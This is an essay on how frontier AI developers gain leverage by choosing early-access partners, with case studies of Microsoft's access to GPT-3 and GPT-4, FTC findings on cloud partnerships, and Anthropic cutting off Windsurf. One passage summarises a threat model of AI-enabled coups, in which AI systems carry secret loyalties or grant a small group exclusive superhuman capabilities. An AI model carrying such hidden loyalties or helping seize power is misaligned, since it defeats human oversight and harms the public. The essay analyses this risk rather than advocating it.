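# Frontier AI developers' choice of early-access partners as a source of power

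## What early access is and how choosing its recipients gives power

Frontier developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability available, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Early access is permission to use a model before it is generally available, or to use a version the public cannot get. Developers often give selected firms, government bodies and testers access weeks or months before the public, and some models are never released publicly. They have mostly chosen the recipients without published criteria, stated reasons or outside review. Whether that choice is a form of power, and over whom, depends on what the model can do, how long the head start lasts and what alternatives rejected applicants have.

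### The forms of early access

Safety testing is the least commercial form of early access. A developer lets an outside organisation test the model for dangerous abilities or unreliable behaviour before release. According to a commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, the research organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way, with the safeguards off. A tester learns early what the model can do, but usually has no product to sell that would benefit from that knowledge.

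In a preview for business customers, chosen firms build on an unfinished model and report problems. A launch-day partnership is often a preview that is publicized when the model is released. For example, when OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft's Bing search engine was already running on it. Such a partner has a working product on the day its competitors can start building theirs.

In a restricted release, only selected or vetted users can use the model, whether or not a public release follows. For example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing of 2026 let a small group of organisations use a model with strong hacking abilities to repair their own software before attackers had anything similar. The reasoning behind such schemes is called differential access. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a way to give defenders an advantage in cybersecurity, with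 access narrowing as risk rises. Under this proposal, everyone should promote wide use of low-risk capabilities, while medium-risk capabilities have controlled distribution and certain defenders get priority. Access to the highest-risk capabilities is refused by default, and only select defenders receive it. Since fewer users get access to more dangerous capabilities, it matters more who chooses the recipients.

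In some early access, which version of a model users get matters more than when they get it. Developers add safeguards to their public models, such as trained refusals and filters that block requests about hacking, but security researchers need to make those requests. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program are vetted access programmes, in which users apply and the company checks them before admitting them. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, contrasted Anthropic's small cohort with OpenAI's argument for broader distribution and graduated safeguards.

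A public release does not always close the gap, either. *Model access for third-parties* lists five ways outsiders can fall behind a developer's own staff. The developer may never release its best model, or release it late. It may add safeguards that apply only to outsiders, set prices too high or usage limits too low for them, or withhold the techniques that get the most out of the model, such as further training on a particular task. The post is about outside safety researchers, but its list applies equally to the gap between a firm with early access and a rival without it.

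### Advantage and leverage

Early access has two effects that people who argue about it often treat as one. Recipients gain an advantage over rivals who have to wait, and the developer gains leverage over everyone who wants early access. That includes firms that never get it, since they too have reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

A lottery shows how the advantage of early access differs from the power a developer gains by choosing who gets it. Suppose a developer has ten places in a preview and draws names at random from two hundred qualified applicants. The ten winners get the same model and the same head start over their rivals as they would if the developer had picked them. But no applicant can improve its odds by investing in the developer, praising it to legislators or dropping a competitor's product, so the developer can't trade access for favours. If the developer chooses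 the ten itself, all two hundred applicants have reason to consider what would please it, even if it ends up choosing the same ten.

With the lottery, the developer still decides whether to hold a draw, how many places to offer and who qualifies, and a narrow enough eligibility rule amounts to choosing the recipients by hand. The developer could also impose the same condition on all two hundred. But it can no longer favor one applicant over another because of how they behave.

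Proof that the chosen firms profited establishes that early access is an advantage, but not that it gives developers leverage, because firms chosen by lottery would profit too. Evidence of leverage has to come from how applicants behave, such as giving something up or keeping quiet to improve their chances of being chosen next time. The comments under *Model access for third-parties* contain a small example. One participant thought METR had a good reason not to disclose any special access, because disclosure might lead other organisations to badger the developers for the same, at a time when outsiders were "relying solely on their goodwill". Another asked why people outside the companies were making the companies' arguments for them. One thread is weak evidence, but leverage would produce this kind of unrequested restraint.

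### Emerson: power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out the logic of such leverage in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He argued that power belongs to a relation between people or groups, rather than to any one of them. X may dominate Y and give way to Z, so "X is powerful" is an empty statement unless one adds over whom.

He defined it through dependence. B depends on A more strongly the more B wants goals that A controls, and less strongly the more easily B can reach the same goals elsewhere, counting what the alternatives cost. A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. Emerson's central proposition sets the two equal:

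$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

Richard Emerson argued in "Power-Dependence Relations" (1962) that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. One of his examples is a home builder who needs a loan. The builder's dependence on a lender grows with his desire for the house and shrinks as other lenders offer more capital. If all the builders in a community can borrow from only one lender, that lender has a monopoly. Emerson left exactly how desire and availability combine as a question for experiment. The same reasoning applies to a frontier developer and the firms that want its newest model.

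Power in this sense is a potential. It shows in behaviour only when A demands something that B would rather refuse, but Emerson held that it exists even when A makes no demands. A developer that has never asked a preview customer for anything may therefore have a great deal of leverage. This also makes the claim hard to test, because a developer with no record of demands could have much power or none. Showing that a developer could extract concessions is a separate task from showing that it did.

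Early users also have some power over developers, who want revenue, fault reports and respectable names from them. The cloud companies that supply developers' computing have an especially strong bargaining position. Emerson called the difference between two sides' power the power advantage. A developer's power advantage is therefore much larger over a start-up than over a cloud giant on the same preview list.

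He derived four ways an unbalanced relation can move back towards balance. The weaker party can want the thing less, find another source, give the stronger party something it comes to value, or combine with others in the same position so that the stronger party has nowhere else to turn. A firm facing a developer could design products that do not need the newest model, sign up with a competing developer, lend its reputation to the launch, or bargain jointly with other customers. Lending its reputation gives the developer a reason to keep the firm happy, but it is also the kind of favour that a developer with leverage might hope to get.

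### Pettit: exposure to an unchecked choice

Emerson's theory measures leverage but doesn't provide a way to judge whether it is wrong. The usual source for that is the political philosopher Philip Pettit's work on domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) starts with single choices. Someone interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Another agent dominates the person in that choice if it can interfere at will, even if it never does. Pettit's example is a worker whose employer could fire anyone who speaks out about the government. Even if an indulgent employer lets the worker speak, the worker still depends on the employer's permission.

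The older literature calls such power "arbitrary", by which Pettit means unchecked, whether or not the decisions are good. Groups can hold it too. Pettit writes that lifeguards hired to watch a beach would dominate the bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A developer has a similar power when it decides which organisations are fit to use a model.

How closely Pettit's account of domination fits early access is debatable, because he limits it in several ways. For Pettit, domination of a person concerns basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society. Harm to a collective body such as a firm counts only through its effect on the individuals in it. In a footnote, he also sets aside deference that comes from a wish to win someone's patronage. A bank that flatters a developer in the hope of a preview is seeking patronage, so on Pettit's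 terms the developer does not dominate it. The case for domination is stronger where a developer can withdraw a model on which people have already built their livelihoods, since that removes an option they had, or where patients' safety depends on their hospital getting a defensive tool before attackers get an equivalent. Emerson's theory explains ordinary previews better, and Pettit's becomes relevant as people come to need access rather than merely benefit from it.

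The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry gives two accounts of what counts as a check on power. On a procedural view, power stops being arbitrary when it is reliably controlled by effective rules or goals that everyone concerned knows. On a democratic view, the people affected must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Wide discretion does not by itself make power arbitrary, since an agency such as the US Federal Reserve has it and still answers to publicly known goals. Choosing early-access partners by lottery would pass the procedural test. Published admission criteria might also pass, provided that the developer cannot rewrite them whenever they become inconvenient.

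### When the choice gives power

The two accounts imply four conditions for this power. First, the capability gap, which is the difference between the early-access model and the best model open to outsiders, must be large, or nobody will much want access. Second, the lead time, which runs from a recipient's first use until its rivals can use an equivalent model, must be long enough to exploit. Third, there must be no substitute within reach. Fourth, the choice must not be subject to review, because a developer that has to give a reviewer its reasons cannot easily say that it chose a recipient for investing in the company. The first three conditions determine how much leverage exists, and the failure of any one can eliminate it. For example, a long lead time gives no leverage if the model is no better than its competitors. The fourth determines how freely the developer can use the leverage.

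If AI progress speeds up, a fixed delay in access opens a wider gap. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with the AI Futures forecasting model's projections of how much AI will speed up software research. In June 2028, people with the best internal model would work at 2.8 times the unaided pace, and people three months behind at roughly twice that pace. In February 2029, the figures would be 84 times and 9 times. With the same three-month delay, the insiders' edge would grow from a factor of about 1.4 to more than 9. These numbers are speculative, and the post says they probably overstate the handicap, because outsiders would mostly do work that AI accelerates less than software research. But the gap would still widen as progress sped up, even if the figures were well off.

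### A worked example

Suppose early access would give a firm a three-month lead over a rival, worth 2 million dollars a month, and would cost it 1 million in total, including fees and engineering. The firm's net gain would be 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 million dollars. The developer could therefore ask for other concessions worth up to 5 million, such as an exclusive contract, a public endorsement or an investment on generous terms, before the firm would be better off refusing.

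Suppose next that a competing developer releases an equal model to everyone after one month. The rival then catches up, which ends the advantage and lowers the ceiling to 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 million. If customers won during the lead stay, part of the advantage lasts and the ceiling rises again. In the table, this remaining advantage is assumed to be worth half a million a month for six months after the rival catches up.

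| Situation | Firm's net gain (million dollars) | Most the developer could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month lead | 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| Equal model available after one month | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Three-month lead, part of the advantage lasts | 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 | 8 |
| Equal model after one month, part of the advantage lasts | 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 | 4 |
| Three-month lead, recipients drawn by lottery | 5 | 0 |

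A competitor's quick release halves the developer's leverage if the partner keeps some of the customers it won during its lead, and removes four fifths of it if the partner keeps none. A short preview therefore matters most in markets where customers rarely switch supplier. The 4 million estimate is on the high side, because a one-month lead would probably win fewer lasting customers than a three-month one.

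The first row assumes that if the firm doesn't have the model, nobody does. If a refusal means the rival gets the model instead, and that costs the firm 2 million a month in lost business, the stake is 4 million a month and the ceiling rises to 4 × 3 − 1 = 11 million. The example also assumes that the firm has nothing to offer the developer. If the firm's feedback and name are worth 2 million to the developer, the firm can make demands of its own up to that amount, and the developer's power advantage in the first row, in Emerson's sense, is 3 million.

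The developer has this leverage because it charges less than access is worth. If it charged 6 million, the firm would have no surplus to trade, and the developer would have taken its gain openly, in cash. Favours become possible when places are scarce and price does not determine who gets them.

### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

The power at stake goes well beyond commercial concessions. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more broadly capable than humans could let a very small group, or one person, seize control of a state, even an established democracy. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, especially soldiers and officials, and their refusal has been a safeguard. Advanced AI could remove that safeguard in three ways. First, leaders could replace human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them. Second, the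 heads of an AI project could give its systems secret loyalties that surface only after the military is using them. Third, senior people in a project or a government could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and use them to gain power until a coup is feasible.

The route through exclusive access involves extreme versions of the same conditions. The capability gap is enormous, no substitute exists, and nobody can review who uses the model for what. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects share their frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, so that no small group alone has such capabilities. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They also call for rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and closer government oversight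 of the projects.

An ordinary preview falls far short of this. A bank with three months' use of a better coding model gets a head start on its products, but it uses the model on terms set by the developer, which can usually monitor that use and cut it off. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry mostly about people further inside: executives, officials, and whoever controls systems that have no outside users. Restricted releases of models with strong hacking abilities are an intermediate case. Cyber offence is on their list of dangerous capabilities, but these releases have gone to many recipients for a stated defensive purpose.

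Their advice on sharing is also in tension with the case for differential access. Every additional holder of a dangerous capability is another possible source of misuse or theft, which is why Ee and colleagues would restrict the riskiest tools to select defenders. A short list, which someone still has to choose, can serve both aims only if the bodies on it can check one another, as a legislature and an executive can. Ten companies that all sell to the same government may not be able to do this.

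### The reply from ordinary commerce

Every supplier chooses its first customers. Publishers send advance copies to the reviewers they prefer, and makers of machine tools try out new models with old clients. Few people think this is a kind of power that needs a remedy. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about defining domination too broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry discusses the problem of "cheap domination", in which a theory finds domination everywhere, so that it becomes an unavoidable part of social life and not worth complaining about. *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) raises a related objection to Pettit: if the mere possibility of arbitrary interference takes away freedom, the existence of markets is a serious difficulty for his theory. Defenders of the theory answer that markets need not involve domination, and that well-ordered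 ones may reduce it by giving people alternatives.

The developer may also be the right party to choose, at least at first. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) grants that anyone chiefly worried about irreversible mistakes has good reason to rely on the companies building the models, since they can act before a dangerous capability spreads and before users could detect it. But it also calls this arrangement a structural concentration problem.

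The reply is right about most previews. Where several developers sell models of similar quality, a firm that is refused early access uses the second-best model for a few weeks, and the example above shows how quickly the developer loses leverage once an equal model is released. The reply is weaker for restricted releases, where the gap may be wide and a public release may never follow. *Model access for third-parties* reported that in late June 2026 the most powerful internal models were not available to the public at any price, and guessed that public models would trail the best internal ones by three to six months.

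For competition to help excluded firms, developers must also compete over whom to admit. If four developers have equally good models but all favour the same large banks, cloud companies and government agencies, a firm outside that group has no alternative supplier. The developers may well favour the same organisations for respectable reasons, since large organisations protect the most users and are the easiest to vet.

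## Microsoft and the first customers of GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI's first selective release had no paying customers. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model that writes text. It published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to produce disinformation. It released a second version in May, a third in August and the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, explains that the releases were spaced out to allow time to study risks and benefits before each larger one.

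Four research organisations had the full model before November, and OpenAI named them and described their work. Cornell University was studying how easily generated text fools people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how terrorists might use the model. The University of Oregon was studying its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin was testing how well software could detect its output. OpenAI also published the non-commercial agreement it had drafted for such sharing, but did not explain why it had picked these four organisations.

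OpenAI's choice of four early-access partners for GPT-2 mattered little. The partners were doing research under non-commercial terms, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. A capable lab that OpenAI turned away could build a substitute or wait for the full release in November. Still, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access to models, partly because testers might otherwise fear losing access if they shared unflattering results.

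### The GPT-3 licence

OpenAI gave an investor, Microsoft, deeper access to its next model, GPT-3. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI had agreed to rent cloud computing only from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. Microsoft then built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Azure. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI kept the model on its own systems. From June 2020 outsiders could apply to use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the developer's computers and get text back. OpenAI received tens of thousands of applications.

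On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3". OpenAI (2020) described the deal more narrowly, saying that Microsoft could use GPT-3 in its own products and services and that nothing would change for developers using the API. The two accounts are consistent if only the right to the model itself was exclusive. An API customer could build a product on GPT-3, but OpenAI ran the model and could change the price or cut the customer off. Microsoft had a contractual right to build the model into its own software and did not have to wait for access.

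OpenAI had little power advantage, in Emerson's sense, over Microsoft, because it needed enormous amounts of computing and had agreed to get it from Microsoft alone. Microsoft got its licence as part of a bargain in which it supplied the money and the machines, so OpenAI could not easily refuse it a licence next time. Microsoft's competitors in cloud computing and office software had the most reason to worry, since the licence was exclusive and they could not bid for one.

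### Five weeks of GPT-4 in Bing

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The same day, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot in its Bing search engine was already running on it. GeekWire reported that people had largely assumed this, but Microsoft had never said so. Microsoft had unveiled the new Bing five weeks earlier, on 7 February, and Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that anyone who had tried it since then had used an early version of GPT-4.

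Microsoft's lead was longer than these five weeks, because its engineers must have had the model for some time before February to customise it for search. At launch, OpenAI gave subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid chatbot, capped access to GPT-4, but developers who wanted the GPT-4 API, including Microsoft's rivals, had to join a waiting list. OpenAI did not open the API to paying developers generally until July, so a search company near the end of the list would have started months behind Microsoft. Before 14 March, such a company could not have been sure that Microsoft had the model, which made the arrangement hard to contest.

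### How OpenAI chose the launch partners

Several other organisations had products or pilots ready on launch day. ETCentric's *OpenAI Announces Official Launch of GPT-4 Multimodal Tech* lists the language-learning app Duolingo, the payments company Stripe, the bank Morgan Stanley, the educational non-profit Khan Academy and Be My Eyes, whose app helps blind people. Mobile Magazine's *OpenAI launches its new multimodal AI GPT-4* adds the government of Iceland, and OpenAI's (2023) product page from that day also named Dropbox and Intercom. OpenAI had separately engaged more than 50 experts to test the model. The launch announcement gave no criteria for choosing partners, so most public information about the choice comes from accounts of individual partnerships.

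Khan Academy's early access is the most fully documented. Inside Higher Ed, quoting a *New York Times* newsletter, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, emailed its founder, Sal Khan, in June 2022. They wanted to work with him to show that their AI could be a force for good, and he saw a demonstration in July. Khan told Gizmodo that they also wanted the model to pass standardised exams and were looking for a few partners with "social positive use cases". Khan Academy's slides date its first look at the model to September, perhaps because its staff joined in then. Depending on which date is used, it had GPT-4 six to eight months before the public did.

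OpenAI also benefited from the partnership. Khan's team noticed that the model was bad at maths, which OpenAI traced to wrongly labelled maths in its training data, and Khan Academy lent its name to the launch. A developer has less leverage over a respected partner it seeks out than over firms that approach it, and Khan could have declined without losing much. A commercial tutoring company with a good product but no such reputation had no comparable way to attract OpenAI's attention.

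According to OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, the country's president initiated its partnership with OpenAI, hoping to keep Icelandic in use as daily life moved onto computers. Miðeind, a local language-technology company, assembled 40 volunteers, who picked the best of four answers from GPT-4 and corrected its Icelandic. OpenAI used the results for further training. An outsider could therefore get access by asking, although few applicants have the backing of a head of state.

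Stripe was already using GPT-3 for simple tasks, according to MakeUseOf, and Morgan Stanley had started exploring it for internal document search, according to Analytics India Magazine. OpenAI president Greg Brockman had also worked at Stripe, a period he discusses in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. That connection may have helped, but a large payments company that already used GPT-3 was an obvious candidate for early access without it.

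Be My Eyes had the most exclusive access of all. OpenAI said in its announcement that a single partner was helping to prepare GPT-4's ability to read images, which nobody else outside the company could use yet. OpenAI's *Be My Eyes* describes the Danish start-up building a virtual assistant with that feature while the feature was still a research preview. It is unclear why OpenAI picked Be My Eyes, Duolingo, Dropbox or Intercom.

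The list looks like a mixture of existing customers and organisations that would bring good publicity. Apart from Microsoft's place on it, there is little sign that OpenAI reserved places for its investors. But the documented cases all involve a prior relationship or an approach by OpenAI's leaders or a president, and nothing suggests that OpenAI compared these organisations with others that might have wanted early access. Choosing partners this way is discretion in the sense used here, even if every choice was sensible.

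### The Startup Fund and Harvey

OpenAI also gave early access to start-ups it invested in that built on its models. In May 2021 it announced the OpenAI Startup Fund, with $100 million from Microsoft and other backers, which offered start-ups capital, early access to new OpenAI systems and Azure credits. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, was one of the first recipients. The fund led its $5 million seed round in late 2022, and Harvey was working with GPT-4 before the model's public launch. OpenAI's *Customer stories* later listed Harvey as having a custom-trained model for legal work, which is closer access than an ordinary API customer gets.

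OpenAI's fund offered startups early access as well as money. A founder who expects to get the next model before competitors should be willing to sell the fund a stake at a lower price than they would accept from an investor who brings only money. This discount is a concession of the kind in the worked example above. The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest that outlasts the deal, because once the fund owns part of Harvey, giving Harvey the next model before its competitors raises the value of the fund's own shares.

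OpenAI also gave early access to GPT-4 to one of Harvey's competitors, Casetext, a legal research company outside the fund's portfolio. OpenAI's launch post cites an analysis of the model co-written by two people at Casetext, and Casetext had released its own GPT-4 assistant for lawyers about two weeks before the post. An investment from the fund was therefore one of at least two routes to early access. A legal start-up with neither an investment nor a research connection joined the waiting list.

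### How investment, cloud contracts and access fit together

The best evidence on the terms behind such deals comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. Among other things, the FTC asked for any agreement or expectation that one partner would get privileged access to the other's products. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

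In these deals, a cloud company typically invests in a developer, and the developer promises to spend much of the money on that company's computing. FTC staff call this circular spending. When Amazon invested its first 4 billion dollars in Anthropic, for instance, Anthropic committed to spend 4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. By January 2025, Microsoft had reportedly invested 13.75 billion dollars in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested 8 billion and Google 2.55 billion in Anthropic. The cloud companies also received shares or rights to profits, a cut of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights over the models.

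Some of those rights concerned timing. One cloud company described its "core ask" as getting models and updates at the same time as another party, whose name the FTC redacted. In at least one partnership, the contract effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. It also stopped the developer from keeping a substantially better model for its own API. More than one partnership restricted what the developer could share with competing cloud companies. The FTC did not say which partnership had which clause.

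A developer bound by such terms does not fully control who gets a model first, because its investor has a contractual right to early access. Excluded firms cannot read the contract. This arrangement weakens the claim that developers give early access to whoever pleases them. It supports the narrower claim that the system favours investors, because the contract states the preference and nobody has to infer it from a list of launch partners.

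FTC staff found that more than one partnership also gave the cloud company access to core technology, such as models, training methods and source code. At least one partnership exchanged employees, and one company described embedded staff as the main way of passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the company's own model became competitive. For a cloud company that wants to become a frontier developer, this access is worth more than a few weeks' head start with customers.

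The study covers only three partnerships and relies mostly on documents up to September 2024. The staff removed many names and figures to protect trade secrets, and they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or measure the effect on competition. But the documents came from the companies under a legal order, which makes them much better evidence of how access works than launch-day press releases.

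### What exclusivity remains

Microsoft has since given up most of its exclusive rights. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports at least three revisions between the start of 2025 and April 2026. In January 2025 the companies ended Azure's position as OpenAI's only cloud provider but did not change the API terms. They revised the agreement again in October, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation. According to a summary by Glenn Lockwood, the API would stay exclusive to Azure until 2032 or until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI as capable as people. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if a panel verified that AGI had been achieved.

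Then, on 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud company.

| Date | Where OpenAI could run or sell its models | Microsoft's licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Azure only | Exclusive for GPT-3 |
| January 2025 | Other clouds could supply computing, but the API stayed on Azure | Largely unchanged |
| October 2025 | API on Azure only, until 2032 or AGI | Partly exclusive, with research methods until 2030 or AGI |
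| April 2026 | Any cloud, but Azure first | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |

Microsoft can still use OpenAI's models in its own products until 2032, and OpenAI's products "will ship first on Azure" unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. The announcement does not specify how long Azure's lead will last. A one-day lead would be worth little, but a three-month lead could be as valuable as the one in the worked example. Microsoft also remains a major shareholder, with 27% of OpenAI according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, and receives a capped share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030.

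OpenAI continued to grant some exclusive rights. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to 50 billion dollars in OpenAI. According to a report carried by index.vn, Amazon's cloud business also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses.

### Did the head start last?

Bing is the clearest test of whether early access gives a partner lasting power, because Microsoft had a new model, a product built around it and months when no other search engine could use the model. StatCounter, which measures web traffic, put Bing's share of worldwide search at about 3% in January 2023, about 3.4% at the end of that year and about 4% by late 2024. Google still had roughly 90%. Even a small gain was valuable to Microsoft, which told investors in February 2023 that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth 2 billion dollars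 a year in revenue. StatCounter's figures may also miss some of Bing's growth, since they count visits from search engines to websites, and people who get an answer from a chatbot often don't visit a website. But if early access had given Microsoft lasting power in search, Bing's share should have grown much more.

Two of the conditions for leverage soon failed. From 14 March, anyone who paid for ChatGPT Plus could use GPT-4 without Bing, and a week later Google began opening its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. Bard was weaker, but Google users who were merely curious about chatbots no longer had to go elsewhere to try one. Google was also the default search engine on most phones and browsers, and having a better model for a few weeks was not enough for Bing to change people's search habits.

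Microsoft's cloud business did much better. Microsoft reported that AI services contributed about 3 percentage points of Azure's 29% growth in the third quarter of 2023, and 16 points of its 33% growth in the first quarter of 2025. Some of this came from privileged access, because customers who wanted OpenAI's models from a major cloud company had to use Azure. Years of exclusivity gave Microsoft this advantage, and the five-week head start contributed little. Capital explains another part. OpenAI is itself a huge Azure customer, and under the October 2025 agreement it committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses also grew on demand for AI without OpenAI's best models to sell, so Azure would probably have gained some AI business without privileged access.

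Of the several assistants Microsoft calls "Copilot", GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, benefited most from early access. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, previewed it in June 2021 using Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on code, and began selling it a year later, before ChatGPT was released. It had more than a million paying users by late 2023. Despite this lead, start-ups such as Cursor later built large businesses with models that anyone could buy.

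Microsoft began selling the Copilot in Word, Excel and Outlook to businesses in November 2023, nearly eight months after GPT-4's launch. Competitors could already use the same model by then, but they could not match Copilot's place inside software that hundreds of millions of people use at work. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, compared with more than 450 million for the office software itself. Copilot has also offered Anthropic's models since September 2025, which would make little sense if its appeal depended on early access to OpenAI's.

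Microsoft's largest gain came from owning part of OpenAI. It valued its stake at about 135 billion dollars in October 2025, roughly ten times the 13.75 billion it had reportedly invested by the end of 2024. Any shareholder with the same stake would have made that money, even without a preview of GPT-4. The same resources now help Microsoft get early access elsewhere. It agreed in November 2025 to invest up to 5 billion dollars in Anthropic, and in 2026 Anthropic included it in Project Glasswing.

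## Windsurf and the withholding of Claude 4

Developers advertise their launch partners, but firms that wanted early access and did not get it seldom talk about it. Windsurf, a coding-tool start-up, is an exception. In May 2025 Anthropic left Windsurf out of the launch of its Claude 4 models. In June it withdrew most of the older Claude models it had been selling to Windsurf, while Windsurf's competitors kept their access. Both companies explained themselves publicly.

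### From launch day to the truce

Windsurf makes a code editor in which AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others write and change programs on request. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports that Windsurf's revenue was running at $100 million a year by April 2025. That month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was in talks to buy the company for about $3 billion, and in early May it reported that the two had reached a deal. Neither company announced a deal.

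Anthropic released Claude 4 on 22 May. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) reported that three competing tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, could offer the new models that day, but Windsurf could not. Windsurf's users could still use Claude 4 by connecting their own Anthropic accounts to the editor ("bring your own key"), but this cost more and took more effort.

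Less than two weeks later, Anthropic cut off nearly all the capacity it sold Windsurf for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf responded on 3 June with its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of its later owner, Cognition, and complained that it had received less than a week's notice. Windsurf had been willing to pay for the capacity and had told Anthropic it wanted to keep Claude among its recommended models. It bought some Claude capacity from other companies that run the models, but not enough. It therefore ended direct access to Claude for free and trial users, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

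The OpenAI deal then collapsed, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. On 11 July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other senior staff in a $2.4 billion deal. Three days later Cognition, the maker of Devin, announced it was buying the rest of the company. VentureBeat reported that Windsurf's interim chief executive, Jeff Wang, said in the announcement video that "we're friends with Anthropic again". By 16 July all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, 55 days after the model's launch.

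### Anthropic's reasons

An Anthropic spokesperson said at first that the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". On 5 June, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, said at a TechCrunch conference, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), he gave the takeover reports as the main reason and limited computing capacity as another.

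The shortage was probably real. Anthropic was still calling computing power "a constraint across the entire industry" in a statement to Fortune (2026) the following April. But a shortage doesn't explain why Windsurf, which was offering to pay, was the customer that had to go without. Users who brought their own keys also used Anthropic's capacity, although the higher price presumably put some of them off.

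OpenAI's planned takeover of Windsurf explains Anthropic's decisions better than competition does. Cursor and Devin also competed with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, but Anthropic gave them Claude 4 on launch day. It restored Windsurf's access within days of the sale to Cognition, which was also a competitor but had no tie to OpenAI.

Kaplan's explanation is incomplete, because Anthropic was already supplying Claude to OpenAI when he called it odd to sell Claude to that company. OpenAI had access until August 2025. Anthropic ended it because OpenAI had used the models to test GPT-5 before its release, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). GitHub Copilot also got Claude 4 at launch, although it belongs to Microsoft, which was a major investor in OpenAI. Perhaps Kaplan objected only to supplying a large product that OpenAI would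 own. The Decoder suggested another motive, that Anthropic wanted to keep data generated by Claude from ending up at OpenAI.

### What the refusal cost Windsurf

Windsurf seems to have lost few users over the summer. Its vice president of product, Akshat Agarwal, called the return of Claude the "users' #1 request and frustration", but the company saw no significant drop in usage, according to TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025). Windsurf had reason to play down the damage, and Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports of frustrated users, some of whom left for competitors. Still, Gemini was a good substitute, and Windsurf must have been hurt more by losing its founders and research team to Google.

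Windsurf's assurance that Claude would stay among its recommended models is evidence of leverage that launch-partner lists cannot provide, because Windsurf was offering prominent placement in the hope of keeping its supply. The episode also gave other start-ups a reason to hesitate before selling themselves to one of Anthropic's rivals, since the buyer might get a product that had just lost some of its best models. There is no sign that this caused the OpenAI deal to fail, and no later start-up is known to have turned down a buyer because of it. But a developer that can make a rival's acquisitions less valuable has power over that rival as well as over its own customers.

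### Supplying competitors

Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, three months before Claude 4, which put it in competition with Cursor, one of its best customers. A year later, Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot together held more than 70% of the market for AI coding tools, in roughly equal shares, according to figures that Brookings cites. When a reporter asked Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, about competing with customers, he called it a "delicate question for all of the labs".

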